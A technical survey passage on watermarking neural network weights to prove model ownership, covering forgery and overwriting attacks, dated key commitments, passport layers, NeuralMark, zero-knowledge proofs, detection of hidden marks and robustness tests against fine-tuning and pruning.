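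The same problem affects marks outside the weights. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, describe it for a language model whose owner reads bits from its answers to two-choice questions. The secret key determines which answer counts as 0 and which as 1. Anyone who chooses those labels after seeing the answers can read any message from any model. Error-correcting codes don't help, since the forged message contains no errors.

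Some schemes without a free key matrix are also vulnerable if the forger can alter the network. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, added a small trainable block beside the marked layer and trained it, together with the marked weights, to produce a message of their own. Using 10% of the training data, they extracted every bit of that message from networks marked with Uchida's method, DeepSigns and greedy residuals. Accuracy fell by 0.15 to 0.61 percentage points.

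### Two marks in one network

A thief can also embed a second mark by ordinary training. In a large layer, this may leave the owner's bits almost intact, so each party can use its own key to read its message from the same file. The weights don't record which message was embedded first. As *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) points out, the owner can still find the original mark, but an outside authority can no longer tell whose mark came first.

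Earlier versions of the network may settle the dispute. Yao and colleagues note that the owner can produce a copy with only the owner's mark, but a thief who started from the marked network cannot produce one with only the thief's. A thief might try to fake an earlier version by subtracting their own mark from the stolen network and calling the result the original. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the owner's mark would remain in the result.

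The test requires owners to keep old copies, and it is less reliable against a forged key. A key that a thief fits to the released network may also match the owner's earlier, unmarked version, because fine-tuning to embed a mark can leave much of the network unchanged. The thief could then argue that the earlier version already carried the thief's mark. Neither side can refute the other without dated evidence from outside the network.

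### Committing to the key before release

A cryptographic hash function provides such a date without revealing the key. It turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same string. Before releasing the network, the owner computes

*c* = H(message ‖ key ‖ *s*)

where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end and *s* is a random number that stops outsiders from testing guesses about the contents. The owner then sends *c* to a trusted timestamping service. In a dispute, the owner reveals the message, the key and *s*. The verifier recomputes the hash, checks that it equals *c* and confirms that the date is earlier than the disputed release. Only then does the verifier read the mark. Hong and colleagues propose this for their language models, but it works equally well for a key matrix.

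The commitment also prevents the owner from later searching for a key that fits a competitor's network. It should include the owner's name, since otherwise a thief who obtains the key could present it as their own. It should also specify the layer and the order in which to read the weights, because each choice left open gives a claimant another chance to find a match.

Liu and colleagues also include the owner's network in the commitment. A thief must obtain that network before forging a key for it, so if the owner commits before anyone else has access, the thief's commitment will have a later date. The argument fails if an employee copies the network and registers a key before the owner commits.

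A claim of ownership can be dishonest even if it has an early date. Liu and colleagues built trigger sets from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that networks misclassify them. Such inputs often work on networks their maker has never seen, so an accuser could commit to a trigger set today and use it next year to claim a competitor's independently trained network. The attack succeeded against every scheme they tested and against Amazon's Rekognition image service.

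An accuser who must register a key matrix before a network is trained has no obvious way to forge a match, because they can't fit the key to weights that don't exist yet. But many developers fine-tune the same public base model. An accuser could fit a key to that model, register it, and later claim to find their mark in every network derived from it. Requiring the accuser to commit to a short seed, from which a public program generates the whole matrix, prevents them from adjusting individual rows. They could still search for a seed that happens to produce a match, so the verifier should also apply the key to the base model. If the message appears there too, the match is not evidence of ownership.

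### Passports that the network needs to work

Fan and colleagues concluded that forging is possible because a network's accuracy doesn't depend on which key someone presents. They replaced the key with a "passport", a secret set of numbers that the network needs to perform well.

Many image networks multiply each channel of a layer by a scale factor γ and add a shift β, both of which they learn in training. A passport layer instead computes them from the convolution weights *W* and two secret arrays, *P*<sub>γ</sub> and *P*<sub>β</sub>:

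γ = average(*W* ∗ *P*<sub>γ</sub>)  β = average(*W* ∗ *P*<sub>β</sub>)

The star stands for the layer's usual convolution, applied to the passport as it would be to an image. With the wrong passport, the layer scales its channels incorrectly, and the following layers cannot use its output.

The message is in the signs of the scale factors. Training adds the term

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max(0.1 − *b<sub>i</sub>* γ<sub>*i*</sub>, 0)

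where each *b<sub>i</sub>* is +1 or −1. A channel's term reaches zero once its scale factor has the right sign and a size of at least 0.1. Eight signs spell a letter: − + + + − + − − stands for 01110100, the computer code for "t". Fan and colleagues wrote "this is an example signature" into one layer of an AlexNet. The network classified 90.89% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with this signature, 82.83% with a few letters changed and 11.44% with a completely wrong one, barely better than guessing among ten classes.

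The owner can ship the passport with the network, which makes each use about 10% slower and requires every customer to keep it secret. Alternatively, the owner can train the network to work both with and without its passport layers, and add those layers only for a court test. The second method more than doubled training time and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.88% to 89.44% for AlexNet and from 93.65% to 93.41% for ResNet-18.

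The defence assumes that no other passport works nearly as well. Fan and colleagues tried to build one using the full training data, but reached at most 84% accuracy with AlexNet and 70% with ResNet-18. Four years later, Chen, Tian and colleagues succeeded with 10% of the data. The signs of the scale factors seldom flip during ordinary training, so Chen, Tian and colleagues passed the factors through a small two-layer network, which made it easier for the factors to cross zero.

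| Network on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, real passport | Accuracy, substitute | Signature bits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 5 passport layers | 88.88% | 88.20% | 80.3% |
| ResNet-18, 10 passport layers | 94.30% | 92.87% | 38.6% |
| ResNet-18, 18 passport layers | 94.81% | 92.11% | 46.8% |

All three substitutes stay within the accuracy losses that Fan and colleagues had set as limits for accepting a passport, 3 percentage points for AlexNet and 20 for ResNet-18. An arbiter could not exclude them by looking for the extra block either. After training, the block always produces the same scale factors, so the forger can store them and delete the block. Accuracy therefore cannot identify the owner, and a passport needs a dated commitment as much as a key matrix does.

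### Letting the key decide the message

NeuralMark, the scheme that Yao and colleagues compared with the 2017 method, prevents forging in a different way. The owner cannot choose the message freely, because it is the hash of the key:

*b* = H(*K*)

Here *K* is a random key matrix, and the hash function is SHAKE-256, a public standard that can produce a string of any length. The owner may add a name or other identifier to the key before hashing.

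Flipping rows no longer works for a forger, because flipping one row to correct one bit changes the hash, and with it about half of the 256 target bits. Gradient methods also fail, because a tiny change to the key changes the message unpredictably. Fan and colleagues argued that forging is always possible when accuracy doesn't depend on the key, but their proof assumes that the forger can minimise the reading errors, which the hash makes impractical.

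The forger can still try keys at random. Yao and colleagues therefore require a match of 88.29%, or at least 227 of 256 bits, which a random key has less than one chance in 2<sup>128</sup> of reaching. The 167 matches that rule out coincidence would be too few here, because an attacker would need only about 1.6 million tries to reach them.

The message also selects the weights that carry it. The owner writes the layer's weights in a row, repeats the message alongside them, and keeps only the weights that stand next to a 1. Doing this several times leaves a small subset that differs from key to key. With 16 weights, an owner whose message is 1010 and a thief whose message is 0110 proceed as follows:

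| | Owner keeps | Thief keeps | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14, 15 | 3, 7, 11, 15 |
| After two rounds | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 3, 6, 11, 14 | None |

Yao and colleagues normally use four rounds. They then average groups of the remaining weights, multiply the averages by the key and train with the usual embedding loss. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.50% with the mark and 94.76% without it.

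The hash has to determine which weights to use. If claimants could choose the weights separately, they could hash a trivial key and then pick weights whose signs match the result.

In the forging test, forged keys for NeuralMark matched 48.56% of the bits on CIFAR-10 and 49.41% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Forged keys for Uchida's method matched 100%. The comparison is uneven because the researchers trained the forged keys for Uchida's method but tried only ten random ones on NeuralMark. Any random key should match about 50%, so the case that NeuralMark resists forging depends on its hash function rather than on this experiment.

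The overwriting test provides stronger evidence. The researchers took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and retrained it for CIFAR-10 while embedding a thief's mark. The thief's mark always read perfectly. The first three rows use a learning rate of 0.001, and the last three use λ = 1:

| Thief's setting | Accuracy of the NeuralMark network | NeuralMark bits still correct | Uchida bits still correct |
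|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 93.65% | 100% | 100% |
| λ = 100 | 93.53% | 100% | 94.53% |
| λ = 1,000 | 93.09% | 100% | 53.90% |
| Learning rate 0.005 | 91.76% | 99.60% | 73.04% |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 91.58% | 92.18% | 62.10% |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 75.20% | 50.78% | 47.26% |

NeuralMark fell below its threshold only when the attack also ruined the network. These runs raised the strength of the second mark and the learning rate separately, so they don't show the effect of raising both together. The outcome also depends on the required threshold. At a learning rate of 0.005, the older mark still matches on about 187 bits, which is too few to pass NeuralMark's test but well above the 167 that would be enough for an owner with a dated random key.

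NeuralMark doesn't resolve every ownership dispute over a model that carries two marks. A thief can generate a proper key, hash it and embed the result by training, and both marks then pass verification. To settle such disputes, Yao and colleagues rely on the owner to produce a copy that carries only one mark, and they assume a fully trusted verifier. A commitment made before release would show more simply which mark came first.

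### Proving a match without showing the key

An owner who reveals the key in court gives everyone present the means to find the mark and erase it from other copies. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by using cryptography to convince someone that a computation on secret data gave a stated result, without revealing the data. *ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to DeepSigns.

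The suspect network and the permitted bit error rate are public, while the key images, the key matrix, the message and the choice of layer stay secret. The procedure has three steps.

1. A trusted party translates the reading procedure into arithmetic constraints and produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. The owner carries out the usual DeepSigns reading with the secret images and key matrix, and generates from this computation a proof that the error rate is low enough.
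3. Anyone with the checking key can verify the proof, without further contact with the owner.

The researchers tested it with 32-bit marks in the first hidden layer of two small networks:

| | Fully connected, MNIST | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 68 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Making the proof | 45 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Checking the proof | 29 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Size of the proof | About 127 bytes | About 127 bytes |
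| Size of the checking key | 16 megabytes | 35 kilobytes |

A weight watermark should take less computation to prove, because reading it doesn't involve running the network. Multiplying 576 averages by a 256-row key takes about 147,000 multiplications. The researchers needed 19 seconds to prove a matrix product with about 2.1 million multiplications.

*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes ZKROWNN as the first complete system of its kind and states that the proof hides both the model and the key. However, the model is a public input in the published algorithm, so a defendant would still have to disclose the weights.

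The larger gap is that the proof does not rule out forgery. It shows only that the claimant knows some key and message that match, and anyone who has flipped a few rows also knows such a pair. Sheybani and colleagues instead assume that the claimant follows the protocol honestly. To convince a court, the proof would also have to show that the hidden key and message produce the hash *c* that the owner registered before release. The published version has no such step, but a proof could include one, since hashing is a computation like any other.

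### What an arbiter should ask for

An arbiter should start with the paperwork and read the suspect network last.

1. **The dated commitment.** The claimant opens it, and the arbiter recomputes the hash and compares its date with the disputed release. If the defendant also claims a mark, the same rules apply to both sides.
2. **The origin of the key.** A seed and a public generator, or a hash that fixes the message as in NeuralMark, leave little room for fitting. A matrix of unexplained numbers with no early date should count for nothing.
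3. **A threshold fixed in advance.** The claimant states how many keys they have tried, and the arbiter adjusts the threshold accordingly.
4. **A reading of the claimant's own network.** Nearly every bit should match. If not, the claimant has the wrong key or never embedded the mark.
5. **Readings of control networks.** These should include independently trained networks for the same task and any public base model that both parties used. With a random key, about half the bits should match.
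6. **A reading of the suspect network.** An expert should take the weights directly from the defendant's system and, if someone has rearranged the layers, restore their order first.

If the parties still disagree about who came first, each should produce its earliest saved version of the network, and the expert should test both versions with both keys. Training logs and dated backups also help, because a thief would have to fabricate a whole development history to match them. Even a clear result doesn't settle whether the defendant had a licence to use the marked network.

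## Keeping the mark hidden

An owner with a secret, dated key can prove ownership even if everyone knows that the network is marked. Hiding the mark still helps protect it after a theft, because a thief who suspects nothing has no reason to attack it. If the thief knows which layer holds the mark, they can attack that layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* lists stealth as a requirement, but *RIGA* treats it as useful rather than strictly necessary.

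Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González measured how much it helps a thief to know which layer holds the mark. They pruned 82% of the weights in their marked image-denoising network, FFDNet, which made five of the mark's 256 bits (2%) wrong. Pruning only the marked layer lowered image quality from about 32 decibels to 25. A thief who didn't know the layer would have to prune every layer, which lowered quality to less than 18. The attack fails either way, because it badly damages the network and changes too few bits to defeat an ownership claim. A more effective attack would also benefit from knowing the layer.

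### Why a mark widens the spread of the weights

Wang and Kerschbaum (2019) made the first attack on covertness in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*. They showed that Uchida's method changes the statistical distribution of the weights. They used this change to detect the watermark and work out the length of its message, which they then used to overwrite the message.

Li and colleagues explain the change with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The embedding loss keeps pushing each bit's product away from zero, but the size of the weights limits how far it can go:

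(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *X<sub>ji</sub>* *w<sub>i</sub>*)² ≤ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *X<sub>ji</sub>*² × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>*² ≈ *M* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>*²

The last step holds because the *M* entries of a key row have a variance of 1, so their squares add up to about *M*. If the weights average zero, the sum of their squares is *M* times their variance. A large enough product therefore requires the weights to have a larger variance.

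With 576 averaged weights, meeting this requirement for one bit takes a *w* only 0.32 long, which is enough for a product of 7.6. Satisfying all 256 bits at once takes a length of about 5, compared with about 2 in the unmarked network, so the variance has to grow.

Wang and Kerschbaum also found that the standard deviation of the weights grows roughly linearly with the length of the message, according to Li and colleagues. A formula that Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González derived for SGD and perpendicular key rows is consistent with this:

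variance after embedding = variance before + *c* × *T*

Here *T* is the number of bits, and *c* depends on λ, the learning rate, the number of training steps and the size of the layer. As long as the added part is small, the standard deviation also rises almost linearly with *T*. Someone who has marked a few similar networks with messages of known length could plot that line and use it to estimate the length of an unknown message.

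### Why the 2017 histograms looked unchanged

Uchida and colleagues had concluded that a random key does not significantly alter the distribution of the weights. They judged this from the shape of a histogram of all 36,864 weights in the layer, whereas Wang and Kerschbaum looked at the spread of the weights. The two findings are compatible because SGD, which Uchida and colleagues used, raises the variance of the weights but keeps the shape of their distribution. Uchida and colleagues also called for more work on steganalysis, the detection of hidden data, before anyone relied on their result.

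In FFDNet, the change can easily go unnoticed in a histogram. The marked layer has 82,944 weights, and the formula predicts that a 256-bit mark with perpendicular rows raises their variance by only about 3%, to 0.001193. The variance measured after embedding was 0.001192.

The mark is much easier to see in the averages over the filters. The embedding loss adds the same shift to all 96 filters, so averaging preserves the shift while cancelling much of the other variation. If the filters were independent and centred on zero, the same mark would make the variance of the averages about 3.5 times as large. Real filters are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide. Anyone who knows the method can compute these averages without the key.

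To notice a change, an outsider also has to know what the layer would look like without a mark. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González considered an outsider who knows the normal distribution of the weights and one who knows only its shape. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

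*P* is the distribution of the marked weights, and *Q* is a smooth curve fitted to the unmarked ones. The unmarked weights have a divergence of 0.018 from this curve.

| Training algorithm | Key rows | λ | Divergence | Divergence in shape only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Random | 5 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| SGD | Perpendicular | 20 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Adam | Random | 1 | 0.278 | 0.211 |
| Adam | Perpendicular | 10 | 0.812 | 0.471 |
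| Adam with rotation | Random | 1 | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Adam with rotation | Perpendicular | 10 | 0.025 | 0.023 |

The high values for Adam come from the two spikes it produces in the histogram. The last two rows show results with the researchers' remedy, block-orthonormal projections. This method rotates the layer's weights and gradients with a secret matrix before each Adam step, and rotates the weights back afterward. Adam therefore evens out the steps of the rotated numbers, each of which mixes thousands of weights, so the spikes disappear. Image quality stayed within 0.1 decibels of the unmarked network's, and embedding took fewer steps than with plain Adam.

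A divergence of 0.02 may be detectable. If someone knew both distributions exactly and could examine *n* independent weights, the false alarm rate of the best test would fall roughly as e<sup>−0.02*n*</sup>, which is tiny for 1,000 weights. The mark is hard to detect mainly because outsiders don't know the unmarked distribution that precisely.

### Learning to recognise marked networks

An outsider can learn to recognize marked weights from examples, which is the idea behind the property inference test. *RIGA* credits the test to Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), whose paper *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* is mainly about trigger-set marks. The tester trains many networks with a mark and many without, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart using the weights of the layer that would carry the mark. The tester then applies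 the classifier to new networks.

*RIGA* trained 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked networks for each scheme it tested, plus 100 of each for the final check. It assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the network's exact layout and the layer that carries the mark, and it calls these assumptions overly strong. A real thief would rarely have all the training data and would have to find the marked layer. A failed attack under these conditions is therefore stronger evidence for a scheme than a successful attack is against it.

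If nothing special was done to hide the mark, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time after ten passes through its training data. *DeepSigns* changed the weights least and was the hardest to detect. Its marks may be invisible in a histogram, as Rouhani and colleagues had argued, but with enough training examples the classifier still recognised them more than 90% of the time.

### Training the network against a detector

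Wang and Kerschbaum designed RIGA to defeat such classifiers. It adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces artificial examples, a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. In RIGA, the network being marked serves as the generator, and its weights after each training step are the examples. The discriminator is a small network called the detector, which compares these weights with those of unmarked networks.

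The marked network minimises a loss with three terms:

total loss = *E*<sub>0</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub> *E*<sub>wm</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> *E*<sub>det</sub>

*E*<sub>0</sub> is the usual task loss and *E*<sub>wm</sub> the embedding loss. The new term is

*E*<sub>det</sub> = −log *D*(*w*)

where *D*(*w*) is the detector's estimate of the probability that the weights *w* come from an unmarked network. If the detector puts this at 1%, the term is 4.6. At 50%, when it can only guess, the term is 0.69. The researchers set λ<sub>1</sub> to 0.01 and λ<sub>2</sub> to 0.1.

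Between these steps, the detector trains to maximise

log *D*(*w*<sub>non</sub>) + log(1 − *D*(*w*))

with *w*<sub>non</sub> for weights from unmarked networks. It receives each layer's weights in order of size, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary and would only distract it. The researchers also keep every weight of the detector between −0.01 and 0.01, so that its estimate changes gradually and gives the marked network a usable gradient.

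This term can be added to other schemes. With it, the classifier in the property inference test rarely exceeded 60% accuracy against Uchida's method, DeepSigns or RIGA. The researchers describe this as slightly better than guessing. With 200 test networks, guessing would reach 60% only about three times in a thousand, so the highest accuracies may reflect a faint trace of the watermark. The test examined the same layer that RIGA had trained its detector on, and a classifier that used other statistics, such as relations between layers, might do better.

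### An extractor that learns the message

RIGA also replaces the key matrix with a learned extractor, a network of three fully connected layers that takes in the marked layer's weights and returns the message. Its own weights are the secret key. They train alongside the marked network to minimise

*d*(*m*, *F*(*w*)) + *d*(*m*<sub>r</sub>, *F*(*w*<sub>non</sub>))

where *F* is the extractor, *m* the owner's message, *m*<sub>r</sub> a random message and *d* the difference between two messages. As in DICTION, which later adapted this loss to activations, the second part stops the extractor from printing *m* for any input. RIGA draws a separate random message for each unmarked network.

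The message can be 256 bits or a colour logo of 128 × 128 pixels. The logo is 49,152 numbers, far more than a key matrix could read from most layers. But the network may not hold that much information, because the extractor has many weights of its own and could store the logo there. The network would then only have to differ recognisably from unmarked ones, and the logo would show only whether a network is marked. An owner who wanted to tell buyers apart would need to show that one extractor can read different messages from different copies.

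Wang and Kerschbaum tested for false claims by giving two owners the same logo, network layout, training data and settings. Applying one owner's extractor to the other's network produced an extremely blurred image in which the logo was barely recognisable, if at all. This is reassuring but doesn't give a false alarm rate. *RIGA* relies on a dated commitment to guard against forged extractors.

### Accuracy and robustness

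The researchers tested RIGA on handwritten digits, 202,599 photographs of faces and 568,454 food reviews from Amazon. The face network classified photographs by gender, and the review network classified reviews by the writer's opinion.

| Task | Marked layer | Accuracy, unmarked | With 256 bits | With a logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Fully connected | 97.92% | 97.80% | 97.32% |
| Faces | Convolution | 95.05% | 96.15% | 96.02% |
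| Reviews | Recurrent (LSTM) | 83.89% | 83.33% | 83.12% |

These are averages over many training runs with different random starts, and the ranges with and without a mark overlap in every row. The mark therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all.

In the overwriting test, the attacker had everything except the extractor. The attacker embedded new 256-bit or 512-bit messages with a fresh key in every pass through the data, but all the original bits could still be read correctly. In the same test on digits, the DeepSigns mark also survived, but Uchida's did not.

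Fine-tuning damaged the mark only when it ruined the network. The researchers counted a mark as damaged when more than 15% of its bits were wrong or its embedding loss passed 0.1. On the digit network, learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02 never damaged the mark. Rates of 0.03 and above did, but by then accuracy had fallen to about 10%, no better than guessing. Accuracy fell to about 50% on the face network and to between 20% and 23% on the review network before their 256-bit marks were damaged.

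The digit and face marks also survived pruning of up to 99% of the weights, starting with the smallest. In the review network, pruning 95% of the weights made about 20% of the bits wrong and reduced accuracy to around 40%. More surprisingly, the digit and face marks survived the removal of more than 95% of the weights starting with the largest. Wang and Kerschbaum infer that no particular group of weights carries the message. The extractor may instead return the message for any layer that is almost all zeros, since it trained only on ordinary unmarked weights. Applying the extractor to an equally pruned unmarked network would distinguish the two explanations.

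### Models too large to train hundreds of times

Both the detector and the extractor need examples of unmarked weights, so the researchers trained 500 unmarked networks for each task. Bellafqira and Coatrieux object that this is impractical for larger networks. They cite a figure of 14 days to train one ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an NVIDIA M40, an older graphics processor. At that speed, training 500 networks would take one processor 19 years. Newer chips are much faster, but training the largest models hundreds of times just to hide a mark would still be impractical. Bellafqira and Coatrieux add that it is hard to find settings at which the network, detector and extractor all train successfully together.

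The attacker has the same problem. Repeating the property inference test with 2,048 networks would cost about four times as much as RIGA's 500, far more than a thief saves by stealing the model. The results of 95% and 60% therefore predict very little for a model that its developer trains only once, because they come from tests in which the developer and the attacker each had hundreds of example networks, and here neither would have any.

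Later tests of covertness have not closed this gap. Bellafqira and Coatrieux ran property inference on DICTION only with LeNet, a small digit classifier, because the test requires so much computation. They trained a detector on 700 marked and 700 unmarked networks, and it was right about half the time on new ones. Its accuracy was also below 60% on its training examples, so it may have been too weak to learn the pattern.

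Other researchers look for traces within a single network, which takes far less work. *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022), which develops the frozen-weight approach of Tondi, Costanzo and Barni, compares marked and unmarked weights in the same layer. In two layers of a traffic-sign classifier, the variances of the two groups differed by 2.4% and 0.1%. The divergences in three tests ranged from 0.018 to 0.090. An outsider would find this comparison harder because it requires knowing which weights carry the mark. *White Box Watermarking for Convolution Layers in Fine-Tuning Model*, by contrast, uses such a trace for detection. Its messages all contain the same number of 1s, which biases the selected weights away from their usual bell curve, and the owner's detector checks for that bias.

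A thief with one large model could make similar comparisons without training anything. Language models often have dozens of layers with the same layout, so a layer with an unusual spread of weights might stand out from its neighbours. If the owner marked a fine-tuned version of a public model, the thief could also subtract the public weights and examine the changes, where Adam's two spikes are easiest to see. Two buyers with differently marked copies could subtract one from the other and look for the layer that differs most.

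Rotating the weights before each Adam step also removes the spikes from the histogram of changes, and requires no unmarked networks. But it does not hide that one layer changed more than the others, so an owner who expects such comparisons should choose a mark that can survive an attack on a known layer.

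## Testing the mark against fine-tuning, pruning, overwriting and retraining

An owner can attack their own marked network before anyone else has a copy. They apply a change that a buyer or thief might make, read the mark again, and record:

- the change and all its settings
- the data and computing time it took, compared with training from scratch
- the network's accuracy before and after
- the number of wrong bits

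A removal test has to measure both the mark and the network's accuracy, because setting every weight to zero erases any mark but also makes the network useless. *SoK* therefore counts a mark as removed only if the share of matching bits falls below the scheme's threshold and the network loses no more than five percentage points of accuracy. That limit is lenient to the thief, since losing five points nearly doubles the number of mistakes made by a CIFAR-10 network that is 94.2% accurate.

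Overall accuracy can also hide damage. *SoK* reports that embedding some trigger-set marks made a network forget one whole class. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this lowered overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points, so the paper recommends checking each class separately. An unmarked network put through the same change is also a useful comparison, because fine-tuning on a harder task lowers accuracy with or without a mark.

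### Why small changes rarely flip a bit

In the 2017 network, each bit's product of about 7.6 was the sum of 576 contributions of roughly 0.013, nearly all in the same direction. Someone who changes the weights without knowing the key raises some contributions and lowers others, so the changes mostly cancel.

If further training moves every average by a random amount of about 0.05, four times the mark's own contribution, the changes to one product add up to about 0.05 × √576 = 1.2. A bit flips only if the total reaches 7.6, more than six times as much.

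Yang, Dang and Chang (2019), in *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, compared Uchida's method with three simpler ways of storing bits in weights. They used a digit classifier and made three changes to it: pruning 40% of the weights and then fine-tuning, rounding the weights, and fine-tuning for 25 passes. Its accuracy stayed between 97% and 99% throughout. These are the shares of bits that still read correctly, converted from their scores, which count guessing as zero:

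| Where the bits are | Before | Pruning | Rounding | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last digits of the weights | 100% | 62% | 50% | 63.5% |
| Signs of single weights | 100% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Correlation with the weights | 99.5% | 71% | 70.5% | 74% |
| Random sums (Uchida) | 90% | 88.5% | 90% | 90% |

The random sums hardly changed. The comparison favors them because they held only 256 bits, a tenth of which were wrong from the start, while the other methods held around 3,000. Still, the ranking makes sense, since rounding erases a bit stored in a weight's last digits but barely changes a sum over hundreds of weights.

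### Fine-tuning

Uchida and colleagues trained networks with a 256-bit mark in the smallest of their three layers, then fine-tuned them without the embedding loss. Every bit was still correct afterwards, whether the fine-tuning used the same images or switched from Caltech-101 to CIFAR-10. Both networks also remained accurate, with test errors of 7.69% and 7.88% respectively.

The embedding loss is a finer measure than the error count because it shows how much margin the bits lost. It rose from 0.00048 to 0.00087 per bit on the same pictures, which corresponds to a drop in the typical product from about 7.6 to 7.0. In the move from Caltech-101, the product fell from about 5.1 to 4.2. An owner who counts only wrong bits would miss these drops, which could matter if several buyers fine-tune the network one after another.

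Yao and colleagues repeated the test on larger networks. They replaced the final classifier and trained for 100 passes on a new data set, with a learning rate of 0.001. In a separate run they trained only the marked layer and the classifier, keeping every other weight fixed. The table shows the accuracy on the new task and the share of Uchida's 256 bits that still matched in a ResNet-18:

| Old and new data set | All layers trained | Marked layer and classifier only |
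|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 93.29%, 100% | 89.35%, 85.93% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 72.49%, 97.26% | 49.97%, 70.31% |
| Caltech-256 to Caltech-101 | 78.48%, 100% | 74.03%, 100% |
| Caltech-101 to Caltech-256 | 45.69%, 99.60% | 39.04%, 93.36% |

When all layers were trained on the new task, the mark had errors only if that task had more classes than the old one, presumably because the weights had to change more. The worst case was an AlexNet moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, with 20 of 256 bits wrong. Training only the marked layer damaged the mark more, since that layer then had to do most of the adapting. But it lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than 22 points, and 180 bits still matched, more than the 167 that an owner with a dated random key needs.

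### Pruning

Pruning removes the smallest weights first, and these contribute least to the sums. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve, the smallest 65% account for only about 17% of the total squared size, and the smallest 80% for about 35%.

When Uchida and colleagues pruned the marked layer in this way, no bit was wrong after they removed 65% of its weights, and two of 256 were wrong after 80%. Removing weights at random, or starting with the largest, raised the embedding loss faster. For comparison, they cite a compression method that pruned the convolution layers of two image classifiers, removing 16% to 65% of the weights in AlexNet's layers and 42% to 78% in VGGNet's. The mark therefore survives most ordinary pruning. They did not give the accuracy of the pruned networks, so the test doesn't show whether a thief could prune far more than 80% of the weights and still have a useful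 network.

When Yao and colleagues set random weights in the marked layer to zero, Uchida's method again held up well. The greedy-residual scheme held up less well. It stores its bits in a few large weights, and a mark that depends on fewer weights is easier to damage by accident.

### Overwriting

A thief who embeds a second message doesn't know the owner's key, but changes the weights much more than ordinary fine-tuning does. In preliminary tests by Uchida and colleagues, a second 256-bit mark flipped 30.9% of the owner's bits in the smallest layer and 0.4% in the largest.

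Two effects explain most of this trend. In the smallest layer, the list *w* can vary in 576 independent directions. The thief's 256 key rows cover 256 of them, and the second training resets *w* along those directions to suit the thief's message. Those directions had contributed, on average, 256/576, or 44%, of each of the owner's products, so only 56% of the margin remains.

The thief's message also adds a random error to every product the owner reads. If both parties embed *T* bits with the same margin in *M* averages, this error is typically √(*T* / (*M* − *T*)) times the margin, which is 89% of the margin in the smallest layer. A bit flips when the error has the wrong sign and exceeds the remaining margin.

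| Averaged weights | Margin left | Typical error | Predicted wrong bits | Measured wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 56% | 89% | 27% | 30.9% |
| 1,152 | 78% | 53% | 7% | 8.6% |
| 2,304 | 89% | 35% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The rough prediction is close in all three layers. The earlier, lower estimate of 7% for the smallest layer assumed that the second mark was added to the first without resetting any of it.

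Even a bit error rate of 30.9% damages the mark without removing it, since 177 of 256 bits are still correct, ten more than needed for a false alarm rate of one in a million. A thief can do more damage by embedding a second mark more strongly than the owner embedded the first. In Yao and colleagues' overwriting test, a much stronger second mark brought the bits of Uchida's mark close to chance and left the network accurate. A large layer therefore protects against a second mark of similar strength, but not against a much stronger one.

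### Eleven schemes against many attacks

Watermark developers usually choose their own test attacks, and tend to pick fine-tuning, pruning and perhaps overwriting. *SoK*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022, tests a much longer list of attacks on eleven schemes: seven kinds of trigger-set mark, one that alters a small share of an online service's answers, and the white-box schemes of Uchida, DeepMarks and DeepSigns.

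The researchers marked a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Their attacks altered the inputs, modified the weights, or trained another network on the marked network's outputs. An attacker who modified the weights had a third of the training data, while one who trained another network had all the training images but not their labels.

For Uchida's method, the thresholds measured on unmarked networks were 57.98% matching bits on CIFAR-10 and 58.17% on ImageNet, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The coin-toss rule gives almost the same figure, 58.2% for a 100-bit mark. Such a low threshold favours the owner. At a false alarm rate of one in a million, 74 of 100 bits would have to match, so more attacks would count as successful.

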